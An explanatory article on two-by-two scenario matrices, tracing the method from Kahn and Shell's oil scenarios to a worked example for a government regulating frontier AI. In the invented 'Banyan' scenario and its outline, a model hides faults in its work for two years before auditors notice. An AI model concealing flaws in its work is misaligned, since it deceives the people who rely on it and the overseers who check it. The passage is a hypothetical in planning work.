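# Two-by-Two Scenario Matrices for Advanced AI Futures

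## What is a two-by-two scenario matrix?

A two-by-two scenario matrix is a tool for planning under uncertainty. Planners pick two very important developments that could each go either way, and combine the outcomes to get four possible worlds. They write a short account of each world and ask how their plans would fare in it. Companies and governments have used this method for decades. *Scenario Building*, a short description from the French foresight organisation Futuribles, notes that planners often use it to test medium- and long-term policy, because it shows whether a policy direction holds up across a range of environments. More recently, groups that study advanced AI have adopted it.

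### An example from the French oil market

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls an experiment at Shell Française, the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where he worked as a planner. It produced one of the early corporate matrices, and one of the simplest. Around 1970, two things about the French energy market were uncertain. The first was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be available. The second was whether the French state would keep its oil regime, which favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, or have to open the market to comply with Community policy as a member of the European Community. Combining plentiful or scarce gas with a liberalised or unchanged regime gives four scenarios.

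Suppose Shell Française had to decide at that moment whether to enlarge a refinery that made mostly heating oil. The table gives a reasonable answer for each world.

| | Gas is scarce | Gas is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **The state liberalises the oil market** | Households need oil and Shell may compete for them. Enlarge the refinery. | Shell may compete, but gas takes the heating customers. Spend the money on motor fuel instead. |
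| **The oil regime stays the same** | Demand for oil grows, but the state limits Shell's share of it. Buy the land and wait. | The heating market shrinks and Shell's share of it stays small. Do not build. |

Each cell, once written out, is a *scenario*: a coherent account of one possible future, offered as plausible rather than as a forecast. Published definitions of the word overlap a good deal, although scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what it means. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the literature, kept the 77 that worked as definitions, and counted the words in them. By their count, a scenario is a plausible story about outside conditions in the future, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. Most of the sample comes from the tradition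 behind the matrix, which may explain part of the agreement.

Anything that shapes the French oil market is a *driving force*, including gas supply, energy law, the number of cars on the road and the growth of household incomes. If a driving force matters a lot and planners treat its outcome as already settled, it is a *predetermined element* and goes into all four scenarios unchanged. Wack explains the idea with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river basin, something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* lists four sources of predetermined elements: demographic trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. Demography is the clearest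 case, since nearly everyone who would be looking for a first home in France in 1990 was already alive in 1970.

A *critical uncertainty* is a driving force that has a large impact but could go either way. In the Center for Scenario Planning's *Impact/Uncertainty Grid*, planners rate each force from one to ten for impact and for uncertainty. A force that scores high on both is a critical uncertainty, while one with high impact and low uncertainty is a predetermined element.

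An *axis* is a critical uncertainty with contrasting outcomes at its two ends, such as plentiful and scarce gas. Wright, a researcher on scenario methods, wants these outcomes to be extreme but still highly plausible. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the British government's science office, adds that the two axes should be independent. The French example shows why. If plentiful gas would by itself have pushed the state to liberalise the oil market, the cell combining plentiful gas with an unchanged regime would describe a world that could hardly occur, and the matrix would hold only three plausible scenarios.

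Finally, a *signpost* is an observable indicator, chosen in advance, that suggests which scenario events are moving toward. For Shell Française, a large new gas contract might have served as one signpost, and a Community ruling against the French oil regime as another.

Wack did not think much of this matrix. Crossing two obvious uncertainties, he writes, gave the company only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", and the refinery table has the same fault. A manager who reads it learns only that the right choice depends on gas and the law, which the manager already knew. Wack valued the matrix mainly as a starting point for analysis. By studying how the uncertainties affected each other, his team began to see that some outcomes they had thought open were inevitable and that others were impossible.

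### Forecasts, goals and simulations

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a number and a date, and events can prove it wrong. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack, who reports the case, thinks forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right, so people come to rely on them, and they fail when the business environment shifts. GO-Science explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the whole system operates. A modeller can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low outcomes, but if the system itself changes, all three may be wrong.

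A scenario describes a possible future without predicting that it will happen. GO-Science tells its readers to expect that no single scenario will come true, although parts of several probably will. Nobody can therefore score a scenario the way they would score a forecast, but a set of scenarios can still fail if what happens resembles none of them.

Harvard Business Review (2013) goes further, claiming that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. That seems only partly right. Every predetermined element is a prediction, and planners repeat it in each scenario, where readers are least likely to question it. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a rapid rise in oil prices during the decade as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how the various players would respond. They were right about the rise, but if a team wrongly treats something as predetermined,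 all four of its scenarios will contain the same error.

Scenarios also differ from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one number, such as the price of oil, and holds everything else fixed. Futurescreening (2015), a blog that summarises research on Wack's private papers, reports his objection that in the real world a single variable never moves alone. Plentiful gas in France would also have changed the price of heating oil and the profits of refineries, and a scenario has to account for those effects.

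A goal describes a future that somebody wants, and GO-Science has separate tools for working with goals. In visioning, a group describes the future it would like. In backcasting, the group starts from a preferred future and works out the steps that lead to it. The ends of a scenario axis need not be good or bad, and most scenarios have both good and bad features. In the French case, the liberalised world with scarce gas suited Shell best, but it was in the matrix because it could happen.

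In a simulation, a computer calculates a result from starting values and equations that someone has written to describe how a system works. Scenario writers debate what the system's rules are, and may describe a world in which those rules change halfway through. The two methods can be combined. For a project on how British society might change by 2050, GO-Science used a version of the two-by-two matrix to write narrative scenarios, each describing a different kind of society, and then modelled the energy system for each one.

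### Plausibility and probability

The cells of the French matrix carry no percentages, which is normal in *intuitive logics*, the scenario tradition it belongs to. This tradition builds futures from participants' causal reasoning and plausibility judgements. Participants ask whether each step in a story could bring about the next, given what the people in it want and can do. For example, oil companies' plans implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Wack's team considered the Saudi point of view and saw that the government would earn far more than it could usefully spend, and that oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in the bank. The team could therefore judge that level of production implausible without assigning it a probability.

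There are decent reasons to leave probabilities out. First, many critical uncertainties are one-off events. France, for example, had no series of past oil liberalisations from which to compute a rate. Second, each detail added to a story makes the whole story less probable. As an illustration, ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being true (0.8 to the tenth power). A detailed scenario would therefore always score worse than a sparse one, even though it is more useful to a planner. Third, a manager who sees 60% beside one scenario will be tempted to plan for that one and ignore the rest, which amounts to using it as a forecast.

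Shell did not keep strictly to the rule. Wack's team wrote one scenario in which oil supply simply met all demand, and nicknamed it "three miracles". The company's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough new reserves at 30% in each oil province, and thought the chance of finding them in all the provinces at once was very small. With three independent provinces, for example, it would be 2.7%. The team could see that the scenario was implausible because it had probabilities for the parts. This check is lost in intuitive logics. A scenario with one chance in three and another with one chance in three hundred can look equally plausible on the grid, but anyone dividing a budget between them has to weigh them, at least implicitly.

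### The three scenario traditions

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario methods into three main schools.

Intuitive logics is a scenario method that relies on group discussion and uses plausibility to judge scenarios. It grew out of Herman Kahn's work at the American research institute RAND and Wack's at Shell. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call it the standard scenario method in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

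The probabilistic modified trends school begins with a curve drawn from past data. Experts list events that could change the curve's direction and estimate how likely each event is and how large its effect would be. In some versions, they also estimate how one event would change the chances of the others. An analyst of this school at Shell Française would have produced a curve of French oil demand with a range around it.

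The French school, *la prospective*, gives most weight to the futures people prefer, because it holds that a society partly makes its own future. Its practitioners often start from a future that people desire or fear and reason back to the present. They also write exploratory scenarios, which run forward from present trends, so the school differs from intuitive logics partly in emphasis.

The matrix is one of more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios that Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) count in *The Current State of Scenario Development*. They consider it excellent but regret that it has become so standard that most practitioners do not know the others exist.

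### Applying the matrix to AI

Four terms recur in scenarios about AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Authors set this threshold differently, so dates for AGI from different sources may not be comparable. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in almost every cognitive field. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

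AGI and economic transformation could each happen without the other. A collection of narrower systems might transform the economy even if none of them was an AGI, and an AGI that cost more to run than human staff might change little for some years. A matrix that used the arrival of AGI as an axis would therefore describe different worlds from one that used economic transformation, even if both had "advanced AI" in the title. A system's capability also doesn't determine whether anyone has aligned it.

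The two uncertainties to use as axes were obvious at Shell Française, but for AI there are too many candidates. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* lists five: how capable the most advanced models will become, who will own them, how safe they will be, how people and firms will use them, and what state international politics will be in. Any two of these would make a reasonable matrix, and each pair would draw attention to different dangers and policies.

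Two axes may also be too few. GO-Science teaches the two-by-two matrix in its toolkit, but its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew on expert judgement and morphological analysis, a method that lists the possible states of many variables, combines them and removes the inconsistent combinations. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each make 64 combinations. A planner who uses only two axes can choose them from the six uncertainties in 15 ways, each of which leaves four uncertainties without an axis.

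## How did the method develop from RAND and Shell?

Scenario planning is older than the two-by-two matrix. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at RAND in the 1950s without a matrix, and Shell's planners tried one around 1970 before moving to other designs. The matrix became the standard technique only in the 1990s, after consultants adopted it.

### Kahn's alternative worlds

Kahn was a defence strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military and now also publishes scenarios about AGI. He studied how a nuclear war might start and what would be left afterwards. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no past cases to extrapolate from and had to imagine how one might unfold. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that such a war was possible and that a country could survive it.

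Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar methods to governments and companies. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, describes a 1963 report for the Pentagon's research agency in which Kahn explained how to construct "alternative future worlds". He thought experts on war relied on unstated assumptions, and he borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of writing assumptions down so that others could check them. An analyst chose themes, such as political and military factors, and listed possible developments under each, for example a population explosion or a ban-the-bomb movement. The analyst then reversed, extended or combined these developments to make a series of worlds. The Alpha worlds were mostly peaceful and prosperous, while the Beta worlds had many structural stresses. The worlds all covered roughly the same factors,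 so readers could compare them.

Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener applied this approach to society as a whole in *The Year 2000* (1967). They listed thirteen trends they believed had been under way for decades and projected them forward. This gave them a "surprise-free" future, the Standard World, in which living standards rose everywhere and new technology made up for dwindling resources. They also wrote Canonical Variations, which departed from the Standard World in different ways.

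A surprise-free future was not necessarily a likely one. In *The Current State of Scenario Development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins credit Kahn with the saying "The most likely future isn't", and thirty-three years without a surprise would be very unlikely. But readers still judged the other worlds by how far they departed from the Standard World, whereas a two-by-two matrix has no central scenario to compare the others with.

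The book became a bestseller, and executives started to attend Hudson's seminars. According to Fosbrook, a hundred corporations, including General Electric, Mitsubishi and Shell, funded the institute's programme on the business environment. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) also traces Shell's method to Kahn and Wiener.

### Shell's first attempts

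Since 1965 Shell had used a system called Unified Planning Machinery to plan six years ahead, on the assumption that the oil business would go on growing much as before. Ted Newland, who had earlier run Shell's operations in Nigeria, was one of the planners who doubted that assumption. In 1967 he and Wack took part in an exercise at the Hudson Institute that looked ahead to 2000.

*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, reports that the exercise produced essentially two worlds. In the first, which Shell named the Belle Epoque, trade stayed free, raw materials plentiful, and multinational companies came to dominate world industry. In the second, the "world of internal contradictions", governments intervened in both producing and consuming countries, and the big oil companies declined and died as the big coal companies had before them.

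Newland also produced a study of the year 2000 at Shell. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, writes that Newland expected the world to need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, and thought the industry was unlikely to supply them without provoking political conflict. Shell next asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, and they reached similar conclusions: spare capacity would soon run out, the world would depend on the Gulf for any extra oil, and the Gulf states would limit production to make their reserves last.

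Shell decided to try scenario planning in 1971, the year Wack joined the planning team in London. Wack describes four scenarios from that year:

- The surprise-free scenario came almost unchanged from the old planning system.
- In a high-tax scenario, the producing countries tripled their take from each barrel, which slowed the world economy and depressed demand for oil.
- In a low-growth scenario, the economy grew at half the surprise-free rate because of recession, protectionism and a greater taste for leisure.
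- In the last scenario, coal and nuclear power took business away from oil.

Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers, counts only three scenarios in the June 1971 presentation. Wack did not get the scenarios by crossing two axes in either account.

The four scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. Wack rejected the usual excuse that managers cannot cope with uncertainty. These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they could draw on geological theory, compare the site with similar rock formations and spread the risk over several projects, but they had no grounds for judging any of the four scenarios.

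### What Wack changed

Wack's team looked again at the countries that would decide how much oil to sell. It calculated, for example, that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then begin to shrink. From then on, Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more oil. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes.

At this stage the team used a two-by-two grid to sort countries rather than futures. One side showed whether a country's oil reserves were limited or ample, and the other showed whether its capacity to spend the income productively was limited or ample. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not use that much money, while Indonesia needed the money but did not have the oil. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend, so none had both the means and the motive to meet the demand the industry forecast. This grid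 was more useful than the French one because it helped show that an apparent uncertainty was a predetermined element.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. The A family began with a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation. In one version private companies dealt with the shortage, in another governments did, and in the last nobody did. The B family, which included the "three miracles" scenario, assumed that there would somehow be enough oil. It was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One B scenario needed about ten years of low economic growth, although a boom was already starting and no government would have tolerated the unemployment.

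This time top management responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and it decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Yet a few months later, by Wack's estimate, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He partly blamed the design of the scenarios, and later wrote that six were "far too many" and that they should have had proper names. In his second 1985 article, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that the six scenarios the futurist had just presented were "impenetrable".

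For the 1973 set, the team drew the future as a river. Shell was leaving calm water and heading for rapids, followed by a "new habitat" in which oil would be expensive and the industry would grow slowly. The team now treated disruption as the surprise-free case. The main uncertainty was how each country would respond, and the team described two pure types, one relying on the market and the other on state direction. It expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards the state.

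Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the rapids by five and fifteen years, roughly the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off, respectively. Wack used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for a crisis that came late, though he did not believe in either. The planners also told each group of managers what the rapids would mean for them. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions, and refiners would be in a low-growth industry.

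The main change between 1971 and 1973 was the scenarios' purpose. Wack at first tried to write a respectable document about the future. By 1973 he was trying to change how managers thought the oil market worked, because he believed they would otherwise keep making the same decisions whatever the document contained.

### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices quadrupled. In a booklet on forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

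Wack's team correctly expected a steep oil price rise in the 1970s, and expected its cause to be political because there was no physical shortage of oil. But the team was wrong about the date by about two years, and its 1972 scenarios linked the disruption to a price negotiation, not a war. When Harvard Business Review published Wack's account in 1985, its introduction credited Shell's management only with being prepared for the crisis, "if not the timing".

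It is less clear that scenario planning deserves the credit. By Wack's own chronology, Shell took up scenario planning because its earlier studies had concluded that power would pass to the producers. (Newland's study imitated Kahn's approach, so it could count as scenario work too.) Other companies saw the same danger. Andersson mentions a BP study that foresaw that action by OPEC, the producers' organisation, would limit supply, and Turnbull notes that several oil companies warned governments of coming shortages. Wack's scenarios probably did more to persuade people of the danger than to discover it.

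The evidence that the scenarios persuaded people inside Shell is mixed. Wack says that the company decentralised further and so adjusted faster than it otherwise would have. But he also says that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts. According to the management magazine strategy+business, Shell often seemed to ignore the warnings in its own scenarios and lost money on bad investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

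Much of this history comes from people with a stake in it. Wack led the team whose success he describes. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) looks back on fifty years of scenario work, including his own at Shell. Andersson points out that Shell also paid the historians who wrote its official history. In *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, Burt (2010) observes that Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, but that few researchers have tested his contribution empirically.

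Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios had much effect on Shell's operations, and thinks business schools largely created the Shell story. Turnbull agrees that Wack and his admirers built up his reputation afterwards, but replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts did influence the company. Turnbull also found signs in the British government's archives that the scenario method shaped its response to the energy crisis. Those archives are more independent than Wack's papers, but they cover British policy, not what Shell built or cancelled. They also show that Shell hoped its warnings would discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business. Comparing Shell's investments before October 1973 with those of its rivals would provide better evidence than any memoir, as would controlled studies of scenario work.

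### Who invented the matrix?

Bishop, Hines and Collins credit Wack with creating the matrix in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden with popularizing it through *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996). Wack's own account only partly supports this. He did cross two uncertainties at Shell Française, but he describes this as an experiment with Kahn's approach and does not claim to have invented the matrix. He classes the resulting scenarios as "first-generation", a type he thought gave decision makers little help.

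Accounts of the French experiment differ on its subject. Wack dates it to 1970 and gives the axes as gas supply and the state's oil regime. Turnbull also describes a two-by-two matrix, but seems to place it in the 1960s and says it set out what the Treaty of Rome might mean for France's methane supply. Andersson refers to scenarios for the French coal market and does not mention a matrix. Wack probably made an early grid, but it is much less certain that he made the first.

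Shell did not adopt the grid as its standard format either. Its 1972 scenarios were grouped into families, and its 1973 scenarios had a branching structure. By the mid-1980s, according to Andersson, the company was contrasting a "Divided World" with a unified and prosperous one. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) reports that Wack advised never writing more than four scenarios, and ideally three, because managers given two are tempted to pick a midpoint between them.

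The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) says in *Scenario planning*, a short history on its website, that it was among the first to formalise the technique, and it lists Shell among the companies that used its approach. But what Bishop, Hines and Collins call the "SRI matrix" differs from the two-by-two matrix because it has no crossed axes. Each column is a scenario that the planners have fixed in advance, such as the expected future, the best case or the worst case, and each row is a subject such as population or technology. Participants fill in the cells.

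SRI researchers thought in opposites. Fosbrook reproduces two of their "trees of alternative future histories", one labelled adept–inept and the other open/closed. These labels look like the ends of two axes, although SRI drew them as trees rather than a grid. Schwartz co-wrote *Seven Tomorrows* (1982), the book that used the SRI matrix. He then succeeded Wack at Shell, and in the late 1980s he helped found Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that taught scenario planning to the leaders of large multinationals. He therefore knew both the SRI and Shell traditions before he wrote the book that spread the grid. The usual label, "Shell/GBN matrix", probably overstates Shell's role and understates GBN's.

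Even the longer account, from RAND through Shell to GBN, may leave people out. In *Scenario Thinking*, MacKay and McKiernan (2018) found early work on scenarios in British public policy that many histories overlook.

### Why the grid became the default

Shell's reputation attracted customers to the method. According to *Four decades of business scenarios*, the oil-shock story made it look like a chance to bet on the future. But those customers could not easily have copied Wack's work, because his team spent years studying producers, consumers and fuels, and had specialists to work out the consequences of each alternative.

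A two-by-two grid takes much less work than morphological analysis, which can handle more uncertainties but requires somebody to sort through all the combinations. Participants agree on two uncertainties and have the outlines of four scenarios by the end of a workshop. The grid also depends less on the person running it, so consultants could teach it to clients without having Kahn's or Wack's gifts. Kahn's scenarios reached executives through his famous multi-day performances, and Wack, who had studied with an Indian guru, thought of his work as a way of seeing.

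Some of the best-known scenarios were still developed without a grid. In 1991 and 1992, a group of South African politicians, businesspeople, trade unionists and academics met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, to consider how the country might leave apartheid behind. Their facilitator, Adam Kahane, came from Shell. The four scenarios they published were based on a sequence of three yes-or-no questions. In Ostrich, negotiations fail to produce a settlement and the white government buries its head in the sand. In Lame Duck, there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive. In Icarus, the transition is quick, but the new government spends more than the country can afford. In Flight of the Flamingos, the transition is quick, the government's policies are sustainable, and everyone rises slowly together. A full grid of three yes-or-no questions would have eight cells, but the group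 needed only four scenarios because the speed of the transition matters only if there is a settlement.

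## How is a matrix built?

Guides to the method list different numbers of steps but mostly agree on their order. A team settles on a question, collects driving forces, sets aside the predetermined elements and ranks the rest. It then crosses two of the critical uncertainties to form the matrix, checks that all four combinations could happen, writes a narrative for each and chooses signposts.

An example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the government of a medium-sized country wants to prepare for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, all of which come from abroad. The country, its scores and the events in its scenarios are invented for illustration.

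### Setting the question and the horizon

A question such as "How will AI change our country?" is too broad to guide anyone's work. PBL's *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a manual from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advises teams to fix the subject, geographical scale and time horizon during preparation, and to decide what to leave out. PBL warns that some studies are so broad that they risk "including everything but concentrating on nothing". If the subject is narrow, however, closely related matters may get too little attention. The government in the example asks what capacity it should build by 2031 to test and regulate frontier AI. It leaves out military AI, which its defence ministry is already studying.

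According to PBL, most scenarios look roughly 10 to 50 years ahead. For shorter periods, a forecast is often enough. The horizon also depends on how long a decision takes to have an effect. The OECD's environmental outlook, for example, considered policies up to 2030 and their effects up to 2050. The government could do the same over a shorter period, considering decisions up to 2031 and their effects up to 2036.

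Ten years may be a very long time in AI, though. PBL recommends scenarios for moderately complex and uncertain subjects, such as Dutch urbanisation over the next 10 to 15 years, and allows up to 100 years for steadier developments such as climate change. It classes claims about unprecedented or chaotic developments as speculation. An AI scenario might become speculative by that standard well before 2036, so another team could reasonably stop at five years. The government keeps the ten-year horizon because a testing institute takes years to staff.

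### Gathering and sorting the driving forces

In *How to build foresight scenarios*, Nova (2006) sorts driving forces into the rough categories of social, economic, political and technological. The categories are mainly useful as a reminder, since a team of AI engineers might otherwise list a dozen technical forces and overlook political ones such as voter opinion.

The forces should describe the world around the planner. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues recount in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that planners at the Finnish food company Fazer first asked what would happen if sales volume fell by 10% or more. The planners soon found such questions too focused on the company itself, so they asked instead whether a key market or a raw material that Fazer depended on might change dramatically. In the example, "our regulator can't hire engineers" is a problem for the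 government to solve, while "foreign developers stop publishing their test results" is a driving force.

The team then looks for predetermined elements. One is that copies of openly released AI models will still exist in 2036, because nobody can recall them all. As with Wack's monsoon rain, the cause, here the models' release, has already happened. "AI will keep getting cheaper" may well be true, but it isn't predetermined, because it extends a trend and the team can't point to anything that has already made it inevitable.

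### Ranking the uncertainties

The remaining forces are candidates for the axes. In its worksheet for workshop leaders, GO-Science asks for at least ten critical uncertainties and allows 45 to 60 minutes to turn them into axes. The example has six to keep the table short. The team scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for uncertainty, then multiplies the two scores.

| Uncertainty (invented scores) | Impact | Uncertainty | Product |
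|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment holds or fails | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pace of capability progress | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Concentration of frontier development | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| US–China agreement on AI | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Economic adoption | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Public backlash | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying a force's impact by its uncertainty is quick but crude. A force with an impact of 5 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 5, the same as a force with an impact of 1 and an uncertainty of 5. But the first is a predetermined element and the second hardly matters, so the team has to remove the predetermined elements before multiplying.

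The ranking is also fragile. If the team had given pace an uncertainty of 3, its product would have been 15 and it would have dropped to fourth place. Averages can also hide disagreement. If five people all score a force at 3, the average is the same as if two score it at 1, one at 3 and two at 5. The disagreement in the second group is itself a reason to think the outcome uncertain, so it helps to ask people for their reasons before averaging their scores.

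### Choosing two axes

The next step is usually to take the top two factors, which in the example are alignment and pace. *n-factorial scenarios* (Roth, 2024) describes taking the top two as still the standard approach.

Fast progress may make alignment harder. Researchers need time to learn how a model behaves, and if its replacement arrives after three months, much of what they have learned is about a model people no longer use. A method that keeps one generation of models under control may not work on the next, and larger jumps between generations leave less warning of failure. Companies racing each other also have a reason to cut their tests short.

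The two axes could also affect each other in other ways. Fast progress might help with alignment if the new models were good at alignment research. A serious alignment failure might lead governments to halt training, which would slow progress. A developer that trusted its systems could speed up progress by handing more of its research over to them. It is uncertain which effect would be strongest, but the axes are unlikely to be independent.

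The team now checks the four cells. Fast progress with failed alignment is easy to imagine, and so is slow progress with successful alignment. The other two take more work to imagine. Postma and Liebl argued in 2005 that scenario planners cross out such cells too readily. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarises their argument as saying that the usual approach tends to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent or logically impossible. The agency adds that judgements of inconsistency can be highly subjective and may not hold up under discussion in a larger group. One remedy Postma and Liebl suggest is to ask what would have to happen for the unlikely future to come about.

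Fast progress with successful alignment might require AI systems to do much of the checking of newer AI systems, and to do it honestly. Slow progress with failed alignment might occur if a chip shortage held back capabilities while developers, seeing no emergency, spent little on safety. Both stories are coherent, so the team has no grounds for ruling out either cell.

Still, the matrix is poor. Its two easy cells are largely the same story with the outcome reversed, since the researchers run out of time in one and have enough in the other. The second axis adds less the more strongly it is linked to the first. The matrix also leaves out who will own the systems the government is supposed to regulate.

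The team therefore keeps alignment, which has the highest score, and looks for a replacement for pace. Concentration and US–China agreement tie at 16. An agreement would probably include rules on testing and might limit the size of training runs, so it would bring back the problem the team is trying to remove. Concentration is also more relevant to the government's question, because regulating three companies is a different job from regulating thirty.

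Concentration isn't fully independent of alignment either. A few dominant developers could take longer over testing, but with more developers, more research groups would try different methods and more outsiders would look for faults. The team can't say which effect is stronger. None of the four cells looks implausible, which is about the most a workshop can expect.

Some consultants compare several candidate matrices side by side before choosing one. *The Scenario Planning Matrix*, a guide from the consultancy Serious Insights, recommends axes that are interesting in themselves and have ends that lead to divergent stories. In its education example, an axis from classroom to online teaching isn't very interesting, because both already exist, along with every mixture of the two. An axis about whether students help to design their own learning offers many more storylines. This is good advice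 for a writer, but it needs some care in policy work. An axis from open to closed AI models would fail the same test, since developers already release both kinds, yet that balance may matter more to a regulator than something more novel.

### Defining the ends

"Alignment holds" and "alignment fails" are too vague to write stories about. If failure meant human extinction, half the matrix would be useless to a government deciding how many testers to hire. If success meant that no AI system ever misbehaved, it would be much harder to achieve with thirty developers than with three, and this careless definition would again make the team's axes dependent on each other.

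The team settles on a narrower wording. Alignment holds if frontier developers' best available methods make their most capable systems reliably pursue the goals that the developers or users intend. It fails if those methods work on weaker systems but the most capable ones sometimes pursue other goals and hide this. At one end of the concentration axis, three companies train every frontier model, while at the other, more than twenty organisations in a dozen countries can train one.

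The two ends of an axis should also exclude each other. Unum, a British provider of employee benefits and the other company that Ramirez and colleagues describe, gave workshop participants cards with opposing claims about the future. For example, the claim that AI drives the creation of high-skilled jobs might be paired with the claim that it contributes to widespread job displacement. But AI could do both at once, creating jobs for some people and displacing others. An axis for whether total employment rises or falls would have been clearer, though less interesting.

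### Writing the four worlds

FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a short guide from a network of artists and researchers, has participants add the forces not chosen as axes to each world. They ask how that world developed from the present, what has changed locally and who the main characters are. The whole group agrees on an outline, which smaller groups or volunteers write up afterwards.

A team tests whether its story works by outlining it. For the world with three companies and failed alignment, the government's team writes down four events. In 2028 the smaller developers run out of money. In 2030 the ministries sign long contracts with the survivors. In 2031 a new model begins to conceal faults in its work, and in 2033 auditors notice. A workshop participant objects that no ministry would sign such a contract without a backup. The team replies that the supplier's tests had been clean for years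 and that a backup would have doubled the cost. Without an answer, the team would have had to change the story.

People remember the scenarios' names long after they forget the axes. GO-Science suggests choosing all four names from a single theme, such as films or trees, and warns against giving the preferred world a positive name. The team picks trees, naming the worlds with three developers after giant species and the others after smaller ones.

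**Sequoia (three companies, alignment holds).** Three companies train every frontier model, and their systems reliably do what the companies intend. Because no rival is close behind, they test each new model for a year, which slows progress. The country's hospitals and tax offices come to depend on rented systems, and in 2034 a price change by one company causes a budget crisis.

**Banyan (three companies, alignment fails).** The three companies race each other and release a much stronger model every few months. In 2033 auditors discover that one model has been hiding faults in its work for two years. By then it runs most of the country's public services, so the government can't replace it quickly. But the government has to contact only three companies, and they agree within a week to stop training.

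**Birch (many developers, alignment holds).** Cheap hardware and published methods let more than twenty organisations train frontier models, and progress is fast because they copy each other's improvements. The models do what their users want, but some users are criminals. Small firms in the country prosper, while its police face more automated fraud than they can investigate.

**Hazel (many developers, alignment fails).** More than twenty organisations can train frontier models, but none can make the strongest ones reliable. Failures are frequent, mostly small and widely reported, so voters turn against AI, investors leave and progress slows. The government bans a faulty model in 2032, but companies abroad keep running copies, which people in the country still use.

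Nova notes that scenarios shouldn't fall neatly into good and bad worlds. That is difficult with an axis like alignment, since nobody wants it to fail. The team therefore gives the successful worlds serious problems and the failed ones some advantages, such as the short list of companies to call in Banyan. A sample matrix from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) lacks this mix. It crosses the pace of technological adoption with social cohesion. High cohesion with fast adoption gives "a thriving, inclusive digital society", and low cohesion with slow adoption gives "a divided, innovation-starved world". Readers can see at once which world is better and may not ask what could go wrong in it.

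### What the new axis changed

If pace had been an axis, the government would mostly have asked how much time it had, and would probably have ended up discussing emergency powers and faster hiring. With concentration as an axis instead, it asks whom it has to deal with and whether it could manage without them. Birch has no natural place in the pace matrix, where successful alignment looked like good news at either speed. A team using that matrix could easily have overlooked the harm that people might do with systems that obeyed them perfectly.

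Pace scored 20 and concentration only 16, so the swap gave the team cleaner axes but dropped a more important uncertainty. The team has tried to make up for this in the narratives, where progress is slow in Sequoia and Hazel and fast in Banyan and Birch. If all four had assumed the same speed, the team would have unintentionally turned an uncertainty into a predetermined element.

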